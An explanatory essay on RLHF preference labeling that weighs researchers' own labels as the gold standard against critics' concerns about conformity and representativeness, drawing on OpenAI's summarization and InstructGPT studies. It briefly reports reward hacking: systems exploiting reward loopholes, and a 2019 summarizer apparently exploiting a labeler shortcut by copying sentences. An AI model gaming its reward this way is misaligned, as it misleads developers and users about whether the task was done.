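# Researcher judgments as the gold standard for preference labels

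## How researchers' judgments enter preference labeling

Preference labeling is a way of collecting human judgments to train AI systems. A labeler (also called an annotator, rater or crowdworker) reads two or more of a model's outputs for the same prompt and marks the best one. Developers pay labelers to do this thousands of times, and each recorded choice is a preference label. Developers use the labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for turning a program that predicts text into an assistant that answers questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores success, but nobody can write one for most of what people want from an assistant. A poor formula can also do harm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes systems that exploited loopholes in their reward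 and scored well without doing the task. Developers can avoid having to write a formula by asking people which of two answers they prefer.

People who label preferences differ from one another, get tired and sometimes click at random. So the researchers who run a study usually write a guideline for them. The researchers also label some items themselves and check how often each labeler picks the same output as they did. High agreement could mean that the labeler follows the guideline, but it could also mean that the labeler already shared the researchers' tastes or picked them up along the way.

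### From one choice to a trained model

Take an invented case. A tenant asks an assistant whether her landlord may keep her deposit because of a scratched floor. Answer A runs to four sentences: landlords normally bear the cost of ordinary wear, a light scratch counts as wear, and she should write to him and ask for the money. Answer B is three times as long. It explains that the rules differ from place to place, sets out what separates wear from damage, and asks where she lives. The researchers have written a guideline of two lines:

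*Choose the answer that is more helpful to the user.*
*Prefer answers that do not claim more than they can support.*

Answer A is more useful to her this evening, and answer B claims less. The guideline's two lines don't rank one consideration above the other, so two careful labelers can choose differently without misreading them.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks what follows into four steps. Labelers rank the outputs. Where several labelers have seen the same item, the developers combine their rankings, often by majority; if two out of three prefer A, the stored label is "A over B" and the third opinion disappears. The developers then fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number r, the score. A common way to connect scores with choices is the formula

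P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is about 69 percent. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. In the last step, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score high more likely.

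Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, as in Direct Preference Optimization. The labels matter just as much there. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method's statistics, comparisons take the place of the correct answers that other kinds of training data supply. If labelers preferred the short, direct answer in most cases like the tenant's, the assistant may well give short, direct answers about divorce and tax too, even though the guideline contained no instruction to be brief.

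### The researchers' jobs

Researchers' judgments can enter preference labeling at four points, and the same few people may be involved in all of them. They write the guideline. They label a gold set, a batch of items whose labels then count as correct. They use the gold set to select labelers and to correct the ones they keep. They also rule on conflicting labels and on hard cases that labelers ask about. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes gold labels as the highest-quality reference available, ideally produced by domain experts or taken from objective records, such as a record of who wrote a text. It also warns that even careful gold sets may contain errors.

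Suppose the researcher who wrote the two lines chose B for the tenant's item because she thinks the second line matters most in legal questions. A labeler who picked A is then marked wrong. After the researcher explains her reasoning, the labeler picks B on the next similar item, and the agreement rate goes up even though the guideline's wording hasn't changed.

Published accounts show researchers combining these jobs in different ways. For InstructGPT, an early model tuned on human preferences and described in a 2022 paper, OpenAI's researchers wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Coyne recounts that they also scored candidate labelers by agreement with their own rankings, with a soft cutoff at 75 percent. That same year, Anthropic's researchers chose not to filter workers by agreement and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless"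 for themselves, but also kept a chat channel open for hard cases.

A more detailed record comes from outside preference labeling. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied how research papers describe their human evaluations by having people read each paper and answer a list of questions about it. The two lead authors wrote the codebook with two senior colleagues, and the leads' agreed answers served as the reference. Three contributors coded ten papers, discussed their disagreements one to one with the leads, and then coded five more, where they matched the leads on 81 percent of the yes-or-no questions. The leads had also sharpened the definitions during those discussions, so the 81 percent reflects both what the contributors took from the text and what they took from the conversations, and no one could now separate the two. Other teams divide the work.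 In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) have one group of experts write the standards and a largely different group label the gold set.

### What an agreement rate measures

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two people choose the same output. A labeler who picks randomly between two outputs will match anyone else half the time, so the chance level is 50 percent. When the labeler picks the best of four outputs at random, it is 25 percent.

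Some agreement happens by chance, so an agreement rate can overstate how often a labeler truly matches the researchers. If a labeler choosing between two outputs truly matches the researchers on a share s of the pairs and guesses on the rest, the expected agreement rate is s + (1 − s)/2. A labeler who truly matches them on half the pairs and guesses on the other half would therefore have an expected rate of 75 percent. With four outputs, the same rate would require a true match on two thirds of the items. Chance agreement also rises when labelers favor one position on the screen. Two people who each pick the left-hand output nine times in ten, without reading, will agree on 82 percent of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha rescale the rate so that chance agreement scores 0 and full agreement scores 1.

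Agreement, whether or not it is corrected for chance, is evidence that labels are reliable, meaning that the same labeler asked again, or another labeler, would give the same answer. Reliable labels may still not be valid, which requires that they measure what the developers set out to measure. If the guideline concerns accuracy and two labelers always choose the longer answer, they will agree every time, but their labels will measure length. Mei and colleagues don't treat agreement alone as sufficient evidence of quality, partly because disagreement can come from honest differences of opinion as well as from unclear instructions.

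In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether the labels record preferences at all. Behavioral scientists have known for sixty years that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from cues in the context. In two RLHF datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions rather than varying at random. When they removed the most inconsistent labelers, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A label can therefore depend heavily on which labelers are kept. Those who remain may still be wrong, since consistency only shows that their answers are reliable.

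A match with a gold label shows that two people, the labeler and the researcher, agree. It is evidence that the labeler followed the guideline only to the extent that the guideline favors the researcher's choice, and in the tenant's case the guideline favors neither answer. Because a gold set gives labelers a right answer to match, agreement with it can look like evidence of validity even when it shows only reliability.

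### Three roles for a labeler

What a label should measure depends on the labeler's role, and Coyne distinguishes three. As *extension*, labelers stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case. Labelers should choose as they think the designers would, and the designers have no reason to keep a label they dislike. As *evidence*, labelers give the designers reason to believe something, either a fact, such as whether a stated dosage is correct, or a community's view, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. As *authority*, labelers give the designers a reason to act because of who the labelers are, even where the designers disagree. Coyne grants that a single labeler lacks this authority, but a random or representative group might have it, as a sort of miniature legislature, if the designers have agreed to let it decide.

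The roles call for different ways of running the work. The table follows Coyne's account, with the questions adapted to the tenant's case.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to reproduce the designers' judgments | Which answer best fits company policy? | Designers' gold labels; agreement among labelers |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant expertise | Given what you know of tenancy law, which answer is accurate? | Agreement among labelers |
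| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Which answer would most tenants find helpful? | Neither gold labels nor agreement |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Which answer should the assistant give? | Neither gold labels nor agreement |

Coyne sees testing labelers against the designers' own labels as a clear sign of the extension role, in which labelers apply the designers' judgment for them. In that role, a labeler who has absorbed the researcher's taste for caution is doing the job well, even if the guideline doesn't mention caution. When labelers represent a population, their disagreement is part of what the developers need to know, and using a gold set to screen out dissenters removes that information.

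Coyne also argues that some mixtures of roles are incoherent. Designers cannot recruit people as representatives of the public and then drop those who disagree with the designers. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers want labelers to track the truth or the community's opinion, in which case labelers who are good at that can serve both roles. Authority and evidence are more compatible. Coyne's example is juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries track the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

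Published pipelines often leave the labeler's role unclear. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labelers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a labeler could read this as asking for company policy, community standards or personal opinion. Coyne suggests, but does not test, that such confusion may partly explain why labelers so often disagree. A company also raises a moral worry if it advertises its labelers as independent while steering them toward its own judgments, because it appears to hand them responsibility for harmful outputs when the company is still responsible.

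Coyne's main recommendation is to give up on a single pipeline for everything. Developers should split labeling into separate dimensions and choose the recruitment, instructions, checks and method of combination that suit each one:

- An assistant's tone belongs mostly to extension, since no fact settles it and the company has property rights in its product.
- Medication dosages call for evidence about facts.
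- Whether it is offensive to repeat the offensive words in a popular song calls for evidence about a community's views.
- Whether to take a stand on a politically contested question calls for authority, on grounds of democratic legitimacy.

By this standard, the tenant's labeler was answering at least two questions with a single click, one about law and one about style. The scheme needs more computing, and it leaves open how to weigh the dimensions when they conflict. Coyne replies that developers must already make that choice implicitly, and that someone in one of the three roles has to make it too. The argument for the scheme is philosophical and draws on how developers describe their own work. Coyne asks for experiments on how much instructions change what labelers do.

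### Practice in 2026

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and they also use gold labels to calibrate and test these judges. On the 300-response gold set of *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for educational models, the AI judge's chance-corrected agreement with the experts' labels was 0.83, compared with 0.856 among the experts themselves. Researchers can also supply the gold labels themselves. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns how AI agents handle private information, the authors labeled 30 test items and compared both AI judges and paid labelers with their own labels.

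It is hard to establish how often researchers supply the labels, because papers often fail to report who did the labeling and how. Two surveys from 2026 offer counts, but they cover published language research, not the labels that companies collect to train their own products. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long machine-written texts, and looked for 20 details that another team would need to repeat the evaluation. The median paper gave seven. About half included the labeling guideline, 77 percent gave the number of labelers, 46 percent reported any measure of agreement between labelers, and around 30 percent explained how they settled disagreements. The coders counted any mention of a detail, however slight, so the real gaps are probably wider.

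The other survey, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), is broader but its method is less precise. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Comparisons and preference judgments made up about 13 percent of the tasks. Papers stated where the labelers came from in 90.4 percent of cases, but mentioned training them in only 18.7 percent and released usable guidelines in 34.1 percent. The figure for guidelines is lower than the one Mei and colleagues found, probably in part because this survey used a stricter test, counting guidelines only if someone could realistically repeat the labeling from them.

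Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that crowdsourcing fell from 46.7 percent of tasks in 2018–2021 to 25.0 percent in 2022–2025, while the share labeled by a paper's own authors rose from 6.7 to 10.5 percent. The rise is somewhat uncertain because, in identifying who the labelers were, the extraction model matched the survey's hand-made gold labels only 59.4 percent of the time, and two human readers matched each other only 66.2 percent of the time. The true share of author labeling may also be higher, since Kunilovskaya and colleagues suspect that authors who label for their own model evaluations often don't say so.

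## The view that labelers should reproduce the researchers' judgment

The case for treating researchers' own labels as the standard starts from the fact that researchers hire labelers to make judgments they would otherwise have to make themselves. A team at OpenAI wanted to train a model to write short summaries of Reddit posts. Its training data came to nearly 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries, far more than the team could make alone, so it hired people to help. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) defines the goal as summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". Such labelers stand in for the researchers, a role Coyne calls extension. The natural way to check whether a labeler chooses as the researcher would is to have both judge the same pair.

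Written instructions alone leave too much open for labelers to reproduce the researchers' judgment. In its instructions, the team listed six qualities of a good summary (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style) and gave more weight to those near the top. The team also told labelers that there were no firm rules for trading one quality against another, and that they would learn to make these tradeoffs through practice and feedback.

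Stiennon and colleagues give an example of a hard trade-off between coverage and accuracy. A woman planning her wedding writes that she is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law while they look at dresses, and that she is having trouble with her bridal party. One summary includes both problems but adds that she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never says. The other is accurate but includes only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second. The instructions rank essence above accuracy but don't specify how big an error a fuller summary may contain. A researcher who picks one summary and explains why gives the labeler information that the instructions leave out.

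Somebody also has to decide what the summaries are for. Stiennon and colleagues call the trade-off between length and coverage an arbitrary decision. When they turned from Reddit posts to news articles, they told labelers to care less about smooth sentences and about matching the article's purpose. They relaxed the first standard because the human-written news summaries had started out as bullet points. The same summary could therefore be preferred under one set of instructions and rejected under the other. Labelers have to learn which set applies from the people who chose the purpose, because they can't work it out by thinking harder about summaries.

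Finally, Coyne points out that when labelers merely extend the designers' judgment, responsibility for the system's behavior stays with its developers. If labelers instead serve as independent experts or representatives of the public, the developers have some grounds for not interfering, and part of the responsibility shifts away from them. When a team says the judgments are its own, critics know whom to question if the summaries mislead people.

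### The copying failure of 2019

OpenAI's researchers had a more immediate reason for checking labelers closely. A year earlier, a team that included six of the same people had supervised its labelers much less and was unhappy with the result. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Labelers from the data company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries at a time, and the main models learned from 60,000 of these choices. The instructions for Reddit posts were only a few lines long. They described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one as containing information that wasn't in the text. The researchers added about 100 comparisons that they had labeled themselves.

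To evaluate the models, the researchers had three labelers vote on each of 1,024 test items. On TL;DR, the Reddit dataset, the 60,000-label model's summaries beat the post authors' own 96 percent of the time. On news articles, they beat the human-written summaries 84 percent of the time. The researchers were right to find these numbers worrying, because the model was mostly copying. It took 71 percent of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98 percent of those in its news summaries whole from the source. An even cruder method, taking the first three sentences of the text, beat the model on both datasets and beat the Reddit authors' summaries 97 percent of the time.

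Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Their instructions penalized inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model was accurate in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries was accurate in 8 of the Reddit summaries and 19 of the news summaries. A labeler who followed the written instructions therefore had good reason to prefer a copied summary to an inaccurate paraphrase.

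That doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to the human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their second explanation is that labelers were rushing and could spot a copied sentence much faster than they could check a paraphrase against the source. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) states the suspected shortcut as a rule: "if the summary copies, then select it." The researchers inferred this shortcut from the labelers' choices, and their abstract claims only that the model "may be exploiting" it. They were more confident that the quality they wanted the model to learn didn't match what the labelers evaluated.

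The quality checks were poorly suited to catching this shortcut. Scale explained the task to a small group of trusted labelers, collected items on which several of them agreed, and tested freelancers on those items. If the trusted labelers used the shortcut, a freelancer who also used it would have passed. Scale only sometimes compared labels with the researchers' own. There was also little time for checks, because the model kept learning while the labels came in. Scale typically had about 30 minutes to return a label, and a poor worker's choices could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. When the researchers later labeled a sample themselves, they agreed with the labelers much less often than with one another.

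The 2019 study makes the strongest practical case for a researcher standard. Labelers from the same pool both trained and judged the model, so their votes could show only that it had learned to please them, which is why Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous." They noticed the problem because they read the summaries and disagreed with the labelers. A careful outsider could also have noticed the model's copying, so the study is stronger evidence for a check from outside the labeling pool than for having researchers provide it. But an outsider could not have known whether the researchers minded copying, since they hadn't mentioned it in their instructions.

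### How OpenAI trained and kept its labelers in 2020

For the next project, the team changed the labelers' working conditions. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the earlier labelers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average. The team now hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. It also collected labels in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check them. Stiennon and colleagues note that the procedure became stricter as the project went on.

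The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same and discussed disagreements with them before drafting instructions for a larger group. Those first labelers had some influence on the standard before the researchers wrote it down, and the instructions answered questions they had raised.

New labelers then went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. After some of the comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept labelers who met minimums for both speed and agreement with the researchers' choices. The agreement requirement guarded against the haste blamed for the copying, because a fast labeler who relied on a shortcut the researchers rejected would probably fail.

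In the main phase, labelers first read each summary without the original post and wrote down what they took it to mean. The researchers had found that this exposed ambiguities that people overlook once they have read the post. Labelers then read the post and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Writing down an interpretation first makes labelers attend to the team's main criterion, how well a summary informs someone who hasn't read the post. This step doesn't involve the researchers' answers, and it could improve the labelers' work even if no one measured agreement.

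Most pairs went to a single labeler, but between 10 and 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a common pool. The researchers used these calibration items to compare labelers, and showed labelers the cases on which they disagreed. The researchers occasionally labeled items themselves to measure how often each labeler matched them. Labelers could ask questions and discuss hard pairs in a shared chat room, come to office hours, and sometimes talk through disagreements with a researcher on a video call. The researchers kept good labelers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

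The researchers also watched for drift, a gradual change in the labelers' standards. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a baseline model. A change in how often labelers preferred the human-written ones would have suggested drift, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

### The confidence threshold

The researchers also wanted to know which labels they could expect to agree with. A label's position on the nine-point scale helps predict this, but labelers use such scales differently, and one person's "fairly sure" may be as reliable as another's "certain". So the team set a separate confidence threshold for each labeler, above which it expected that person's labels to match the researchers' 80 percent of the time on average.

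Suppose the middle of the scale means no preference, a label can be one to four points away from it, and two labelers each divide their labels equally among these four distances.

| Distance from the middle | First labeler matches researchers | Second labeler matches researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 55% | 50% |
| 2 points | 70% | 60% |
| 3 points | 80% | 70% |
| 4 points | 90% | 90% |

The first labeler's threshold is two points, because her labels at two points or more match the researchers' 80 percent of the time on average (the mean of 70, 80 and 90). The second labeler's threshold is three, because his labels reach that average only at three points or more (the mean of 70 and 90). Since 80 percent is an average, some of the labels it covers are less reliable. At exactly three points, the second labeler still differs from the researchers 30 percent of the time.

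Stiennon and colleagues used the threshold only to filter the validation set, the items they held back for choosing among finished reward models, and not to select training labels. They trained between three and ten versions of a reward model on the same labels, from different random starting points, and kept the one that performed best on the held-back items. The researchers' judgment therefore also influenced which reward model they kept, because the items left after filtering were those where labelers were most likely to agree with them. The filter probably favored easy pairs as well, since people tend to be most confident about those.

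### What the new procedure achieved

In 2019, labelers almost always preferred a Reddit post's opening sentences to its author's own summary. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues reported that simple copying did poorly with their labelers on Reddit posts, and that these labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. These results are what one would expect if the researchers had got their intent across. But the team had changed the pay, timetable, instructions, training and selection of posts all at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the agreement checks alone.

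On news articles, the trained labelers still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary, rating them 6.23 out of 7 on average against 5.54. The copied openings were longer, which explained much of the gap, but not all of it. The researchers suspected a mistake, so they went through a sample of 143 judgments and read the labelers' explanations for the 20 that rated the copied opening at least three points higher. Thirteen of the 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, because they had originally been highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

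In 2019 a largely overlapping team had looked at human-written summaries from the same news dataset and found them accurate and better than the copied openings. If the researchers had marked labelers wrong whenever the two groups disagreed, they might never have discovered the flaws. A defender of the researcher standard can reply that the researchers still made the final judgment, and sided with the labelers. That is fair, but it depends on the researchers being willing to change their minds, and a gold label stays the same unless someone goes back and corrects it.

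### Intent and the people it affects

The argument from intent shows that researchers are good judges of whether labelers have understood what the researchers want, but it doesn't show that what they want is good for the people who will use the model. If the team had wanted summaries that made every post sound more dramatic than it was, the same training, chat room and video calls could have taught labelers to prefer them, and labelers could have agreed with researchers just as often.

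Length is a milder, real example. The 2020 labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that its models ended up writing summaries as long as allowed. When the researchers controlled for length, labelers preferred the larger model's summaries to the posters' own 65 percent of the time, down from 70 percent. Agreement between labelers and researchers can't show whether people browsing Reddit want the extra words.

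The gap widens when designers want labelers to track the truth or a community's opinion. The researcher's own label is then one more estimate, possibly a worse one than the labeler's. Coyne warns that the extension role risks elitism and paternalism because it leaves decisions that affect many people to an arbitrary few.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, who defended the researcher standard, had already accepted much of this criticism in 2020. They wrote that their method can train a model toward a well-defined behavior but is "not a method for determining what the desired model behavior should be." They thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. For more complex tasks, on which people might disagree about the right behavior, they wrote that researcher labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard. They argued that people from the affected groups should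 help define good behavior and that developers should hire them as labelers.

This reply narrows the view to the quite defensible claim that people who have legitimately settled the goal can test whether labelers have grasped it. It is harder to say which tasks are simple enough for researchers to settle the goal alone. Summarization was supposed to be one, but Stiennon and colleagues also describe their comparisons as "quite difficult and subjective". Settling the goal and teaching it also overlapped in practice, since the team worked out its standard partly by labeling before it wrote the instructions.

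The practice soon spread beyond summaries to InstructGPT, which had to respond to many kinds of requests, including sensitive ones. In a passage that Coyne quotes, its researchers say they were "aligning to our preferences". This disclosure helps with accountability because it shows readers whose standard the model followed. But a general assistant, much more than a summarizer, handles tasks on which people disagree, and the 2020 team had advised against relying on researchers' labels for such tasks.

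Developers could keep the procedure and change who sets the standard. Coyne describes a related arrangement in Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group, chosen for example because it is representative, writes the principles and a language model applies them. The model then extends that group's judgments instead of the designers'. With human labelers, members of an affected group could make the first comparisons, draft the instructions and explain their choices to trainees. This would take them a lot of time. Stiennon and colleagues list the hours researchers spent on quality control among the reasons their data was expensive.

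## The view that agreement with researchers measures conformity to a small group

Critics of the researcher standard argue that when labelers learn to choose as researchers would, a high agreement rate may show only how closely they conform to a few people at one company. The best-documented case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the test the researchers used to decide which labelers to hire.

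### The InstructGPT screening test

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a site for freelancers. OpenAI's customers sent the models all kinds of requests, some on controversial or distressing subjects, so the researchers wanted labelers who would notice harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. They tested candidates in four ways.

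| Criterion | What candidates did | How the researchers judged them | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging sensitive text | Marked prompts and outputs that could stir strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political text | Agreement with the researchers' own labels | 75% |
| Ranking outputs | Ranked several outputs for the same prompt by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' own labels | 75% |
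| Writing answers | Answered a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance | Average of the researchers' scores from 1 to 7 | 6 |
| Self-assessment | Named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech | The researchers' judgment of what the team as a whole could cover | None given |

The researchers removed names from the results and picked people who did well on all four criteria. Ouyang and colleagues say that because the last criterion was subjective, they "ultimately chose labelers subjectively" and used the cutoffs as a guide. They could therefore accept a candidate with 73 percent agreement and reject one with 80 percent.

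Three of the four criteria reward candidates for matching the researchers. Flagging and ranking were scored against the researchers' own labels. The writing test had no such labels, but its scores were based on the researchers' idea of a good reply. Suppose a prompt asks how to tell one's parents about leaving their religion. A candidate would lose points for a reply that her own community would find tactful but the researchers would find evasive.

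Only the self-assessment covered knowledge that the researchers might lack, and it relied on the candidates' word. OpenAI wanted a team that could recognize sensitive content in many areas, and it used the self-assessment as a substitute for hiring by demographic group, which it couldn't do for legal reasons. Coyne considers both the self-assessment and the flagging test out of place in a process that otherwise extends the designers' judgment, because they seem meant to find people with independent knowledge. That is a fair description of the self-assessment, but it fits the flagging test less well, because a candidate who knew more than the researchers could lose marks for it.

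The cutoffs were not very strict. If the researchers scored rankings pair by pair, a candidate could average 75 percent while guessing on half the pairs. If only a fifth of the flagging items were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would score 80 percent. So the test can't have selected 40 people who all judged exactly as the researchers did. But a careless mistake and a considered disagreement lowered a candidate's score equally, so someone who often disagreed for good reasons could make few ordinary mistakes and still pass.

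### Why sensitive speech is the hardest case

Suppose a flagging test has 100 passages, and 20 of them contain an expression that people in one candidate's home region know as an ethnic insult. The researchers don't know the expression and left those passages unflagged. The candidate flags all 20. She matches the researchers on 72 of the other 80, so her agreement rate is 72 percent, just below the cutoff. A second candidate is equally careful but doesn't know the expression, so he leaves the 20 passages unflagged and scores 92 percent. The researchers wanted people who could spot what they themselves would miss, but the candidate who missed the insult scored higher. They could discover this by reading the first candidate's answers, though the agreement rate alone would give them no reason to read them, and a soft cutoff would allow them to hire her.

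Researchers and labelers do disagree about such material. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), a paper on building content filters, cites a hate-speech study in which the study's authors, amateur labelers and expert labelers reached only 14 percent agreement. Most of the disagreements were over content that the authors labeled as hate speech and the labelers didn't. If the authors had hired people based on agreement with their own labels, they might well have rejected experts as well as amateurs.

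Some of the disagreement follows group lines. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 on how people label data. It cites a finding that labelers are much more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. It also cites a system that lets developers choose which kinds of labelers make up a simulated jury. Changing the jury's composition changed 14 percent of the verdicts on whether a comment was toxic.

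Group membership is a weak guide to how any one person will label. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual labelers' answers with the combined label for each item. The average agreement score was 0.42 for White labelers and 0.37 for Black labelers, a statistically significant gap. But the scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.26, five times the gap, and the differences between political groups were not significant. The study shows that a single standard can fit one group slightly better than another. However, its standard came from pooling many labelers, so the result doesn't show how well a few researchers' labels would fit either group.

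### OpenAI's concessions

Ouyang and colleagues concede much of this in a section titled "Who are we aligning to?" They write that their labelers' preferences depended on the instructions, who gave them, and the fact that labeling was a paid job. They say the model also learned their own preferences, through the instructions and a chat room. They describe the model as aligned to a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than to broader human values.

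Ouyang and colleagues name OpenAI's customers as another influence, since customers wrote most of the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which tilted the group toward the company's networks. The researchers aimed to show that the technique can align a model to a particular group for a particular purpose, and they say they aren't claiming that researchers, labelers or customers are the right source of preferences.

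"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) calls OpenAI's contractors "clearly not representative" of the people who will use the models or be affected by them. OpenAI kept the team small to stay in close contact with it. To save money, it usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so most items have no record of whether another contractor would have disagreed. The paper also suggests that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to labelers from that group.

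Given these admissions, OpenAI can't fairly be accused of passing off its own preferences as everyone's. But the admissions don't reduce the labels' dependence on the researchers, and Ouyang and colleagues could not say how large it was. They call for more study of how different instructions affect the labels and therefore the model.

### The critics' arguments

Casper, Davies and colleagues make the argument from selection most directly in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, and say that the exact cause is unclear. They note that OpenAI chose labelers for their agreement with researchers, which "suggests a clear selection effect" in how it collected preferences. They call the choice of instructions a second layer of arbitrary choice, and knew of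 no public research on its effects at the time.

OpenAI's screening test is good evidence that the labelers weren't a random draw from the candidates, but much weaker evidence about what caused the political bias. The labelers' ages or nationalities could have contributed, as Casper and colleagues recognize, and so could the instructions. The test they cite was also used for InstructGPT, while the bias they describe is in ChatGPT models, and outsiders can't easily trace a connection between the two. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values for their models, also concludes that InstructGPT's screening mainly considered agreement between labelers and developers, but it found no further information about labelers for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work.

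Casper and colleagues think that better methods could largely solve the problem of choosing representative labelers. But they consider it a fundamental limitation of RLHF that a single reward model fit to everyone's choices can't represent a diverse society, because the majority wins when preferences differ. Even if OpenAI had dropped its agreement test and hired more dissenters, the reward model might still have averaged away much of their disagreement.

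Another objection is that small independent groups should not make value judgments that affect society broadly. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk et al., 2023), a survey of research on training language models with human feedback, calls this "dangerous" and argues that people accept goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness because the words are abstract enough for everyone to read their own meaning into them. Someone then has to decide what "harmless" means for a particular answer. At least 13 of the surveyed papers relied on their own authors for jobs such as writing test questions or evaluating outputs, and authors who do none of this can still influence the feedback by writing the guidelines. Kirk and colleagues would rather keep such value judgments close to existing law.

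This objection applies to the written instructions as well as the agreement test. Even if OpenAI's labelers had ignored the researchers' tastes and followed the instructions exactly, a small group would still have written those instructions, so Kirk and colleagues would have the same complaint. A clearer guideline could satisfy critics who worry about conformity to unstated tastes, but critics who worry about legitimacy would also want to know who had approved it.

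Munir and colleagues reviewed studies in which the threat of non-payment led workers in the Global South to suppress their own cultural views and guess what the client wanted. They call this "performative alignment." A labeler in this position can match the researchers by predicting their answers, without sharing their taste or finding their guideline convincing. Removing labelers or labels that diverge from the rest is one way to raise agreement scores. Munir and colleagues say that high scores require it, which is too strong, since clearer instructions and better training can also raise agreement.

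OpenAI's survey of its labelers gives little sign of such pressure, but none of the five statements they rated was about whether they had set their own views aside. Of the 19 who answered, 17 agreed that the pay was fair, all were glad overall that they had done the work, and labelers said they appreciated how much the researchers communicated with them. Someone who is well paid and well treated may also be content to give the client the answers it wants.

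*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) reviews twenty years of work on Arabic language technology. It reports that when one person settles disagreements between labelers, models trained on the result also learn that person's demographic perspective, even if the guidelines ask for neutrality. The review relies on studies of English for this claim and says that researchers have barely examined the question for Arabic. It also says that researchers who want clean labels write guidelines to minimize disagreement and pick tasks on which labelers will agree, and those tasks tend to be less socially significant.

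Coyne offers the best defense against the charge of conformity. Labelers in the extension role don't need to represent the public, and one would expect the pool to lean toward people who resemble the designers. But this defense is weak for sensitive speech, because Coyne leaves questions of offensiveness to the community's views.

### Teaching or selection

OpenAI does not appear to have chosen InstructGPT's labelers to resemble its own San Francisco staff. It sent the labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of them answered. Just over half described themselves as Southeast Asian and about a third as white. They reported ten nationalities, with Filipinos and Bangladeshis the most common at 22 percent each, followed by Americans at 17 percent. About three quarters were under 35, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree.

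A defender of the researcher standard can use these figures to argue that people from such different places are unlikely to have started out with the researchers' tastes. If they agreed with the researchers, they more likely learned the standard from the instructions, the training and the chat room. All 19 said the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. Ouyang and colleagues also mention that the screening used a labeling task with detailed instructions, so even a candidate's first scores may partly reflect careful reading.

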